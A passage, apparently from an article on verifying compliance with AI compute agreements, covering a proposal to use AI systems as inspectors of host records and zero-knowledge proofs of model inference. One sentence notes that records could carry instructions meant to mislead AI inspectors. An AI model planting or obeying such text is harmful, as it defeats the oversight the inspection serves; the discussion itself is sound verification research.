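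Even perfect records do not show whether the host kept to the agreement. Software can check exactly whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether somebody used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors, which could re-examine old records as they improve. But the records could contain instructions meant to mislead these systems.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the clusters that repeat the work, so that no inspector's processor would have to handle the host's data there. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take 28 chips about a day. But these systems normally require the host to reveal the model's architecture. They also calculate with whole numbers, so they do not reproduce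 the rounding of the original work.
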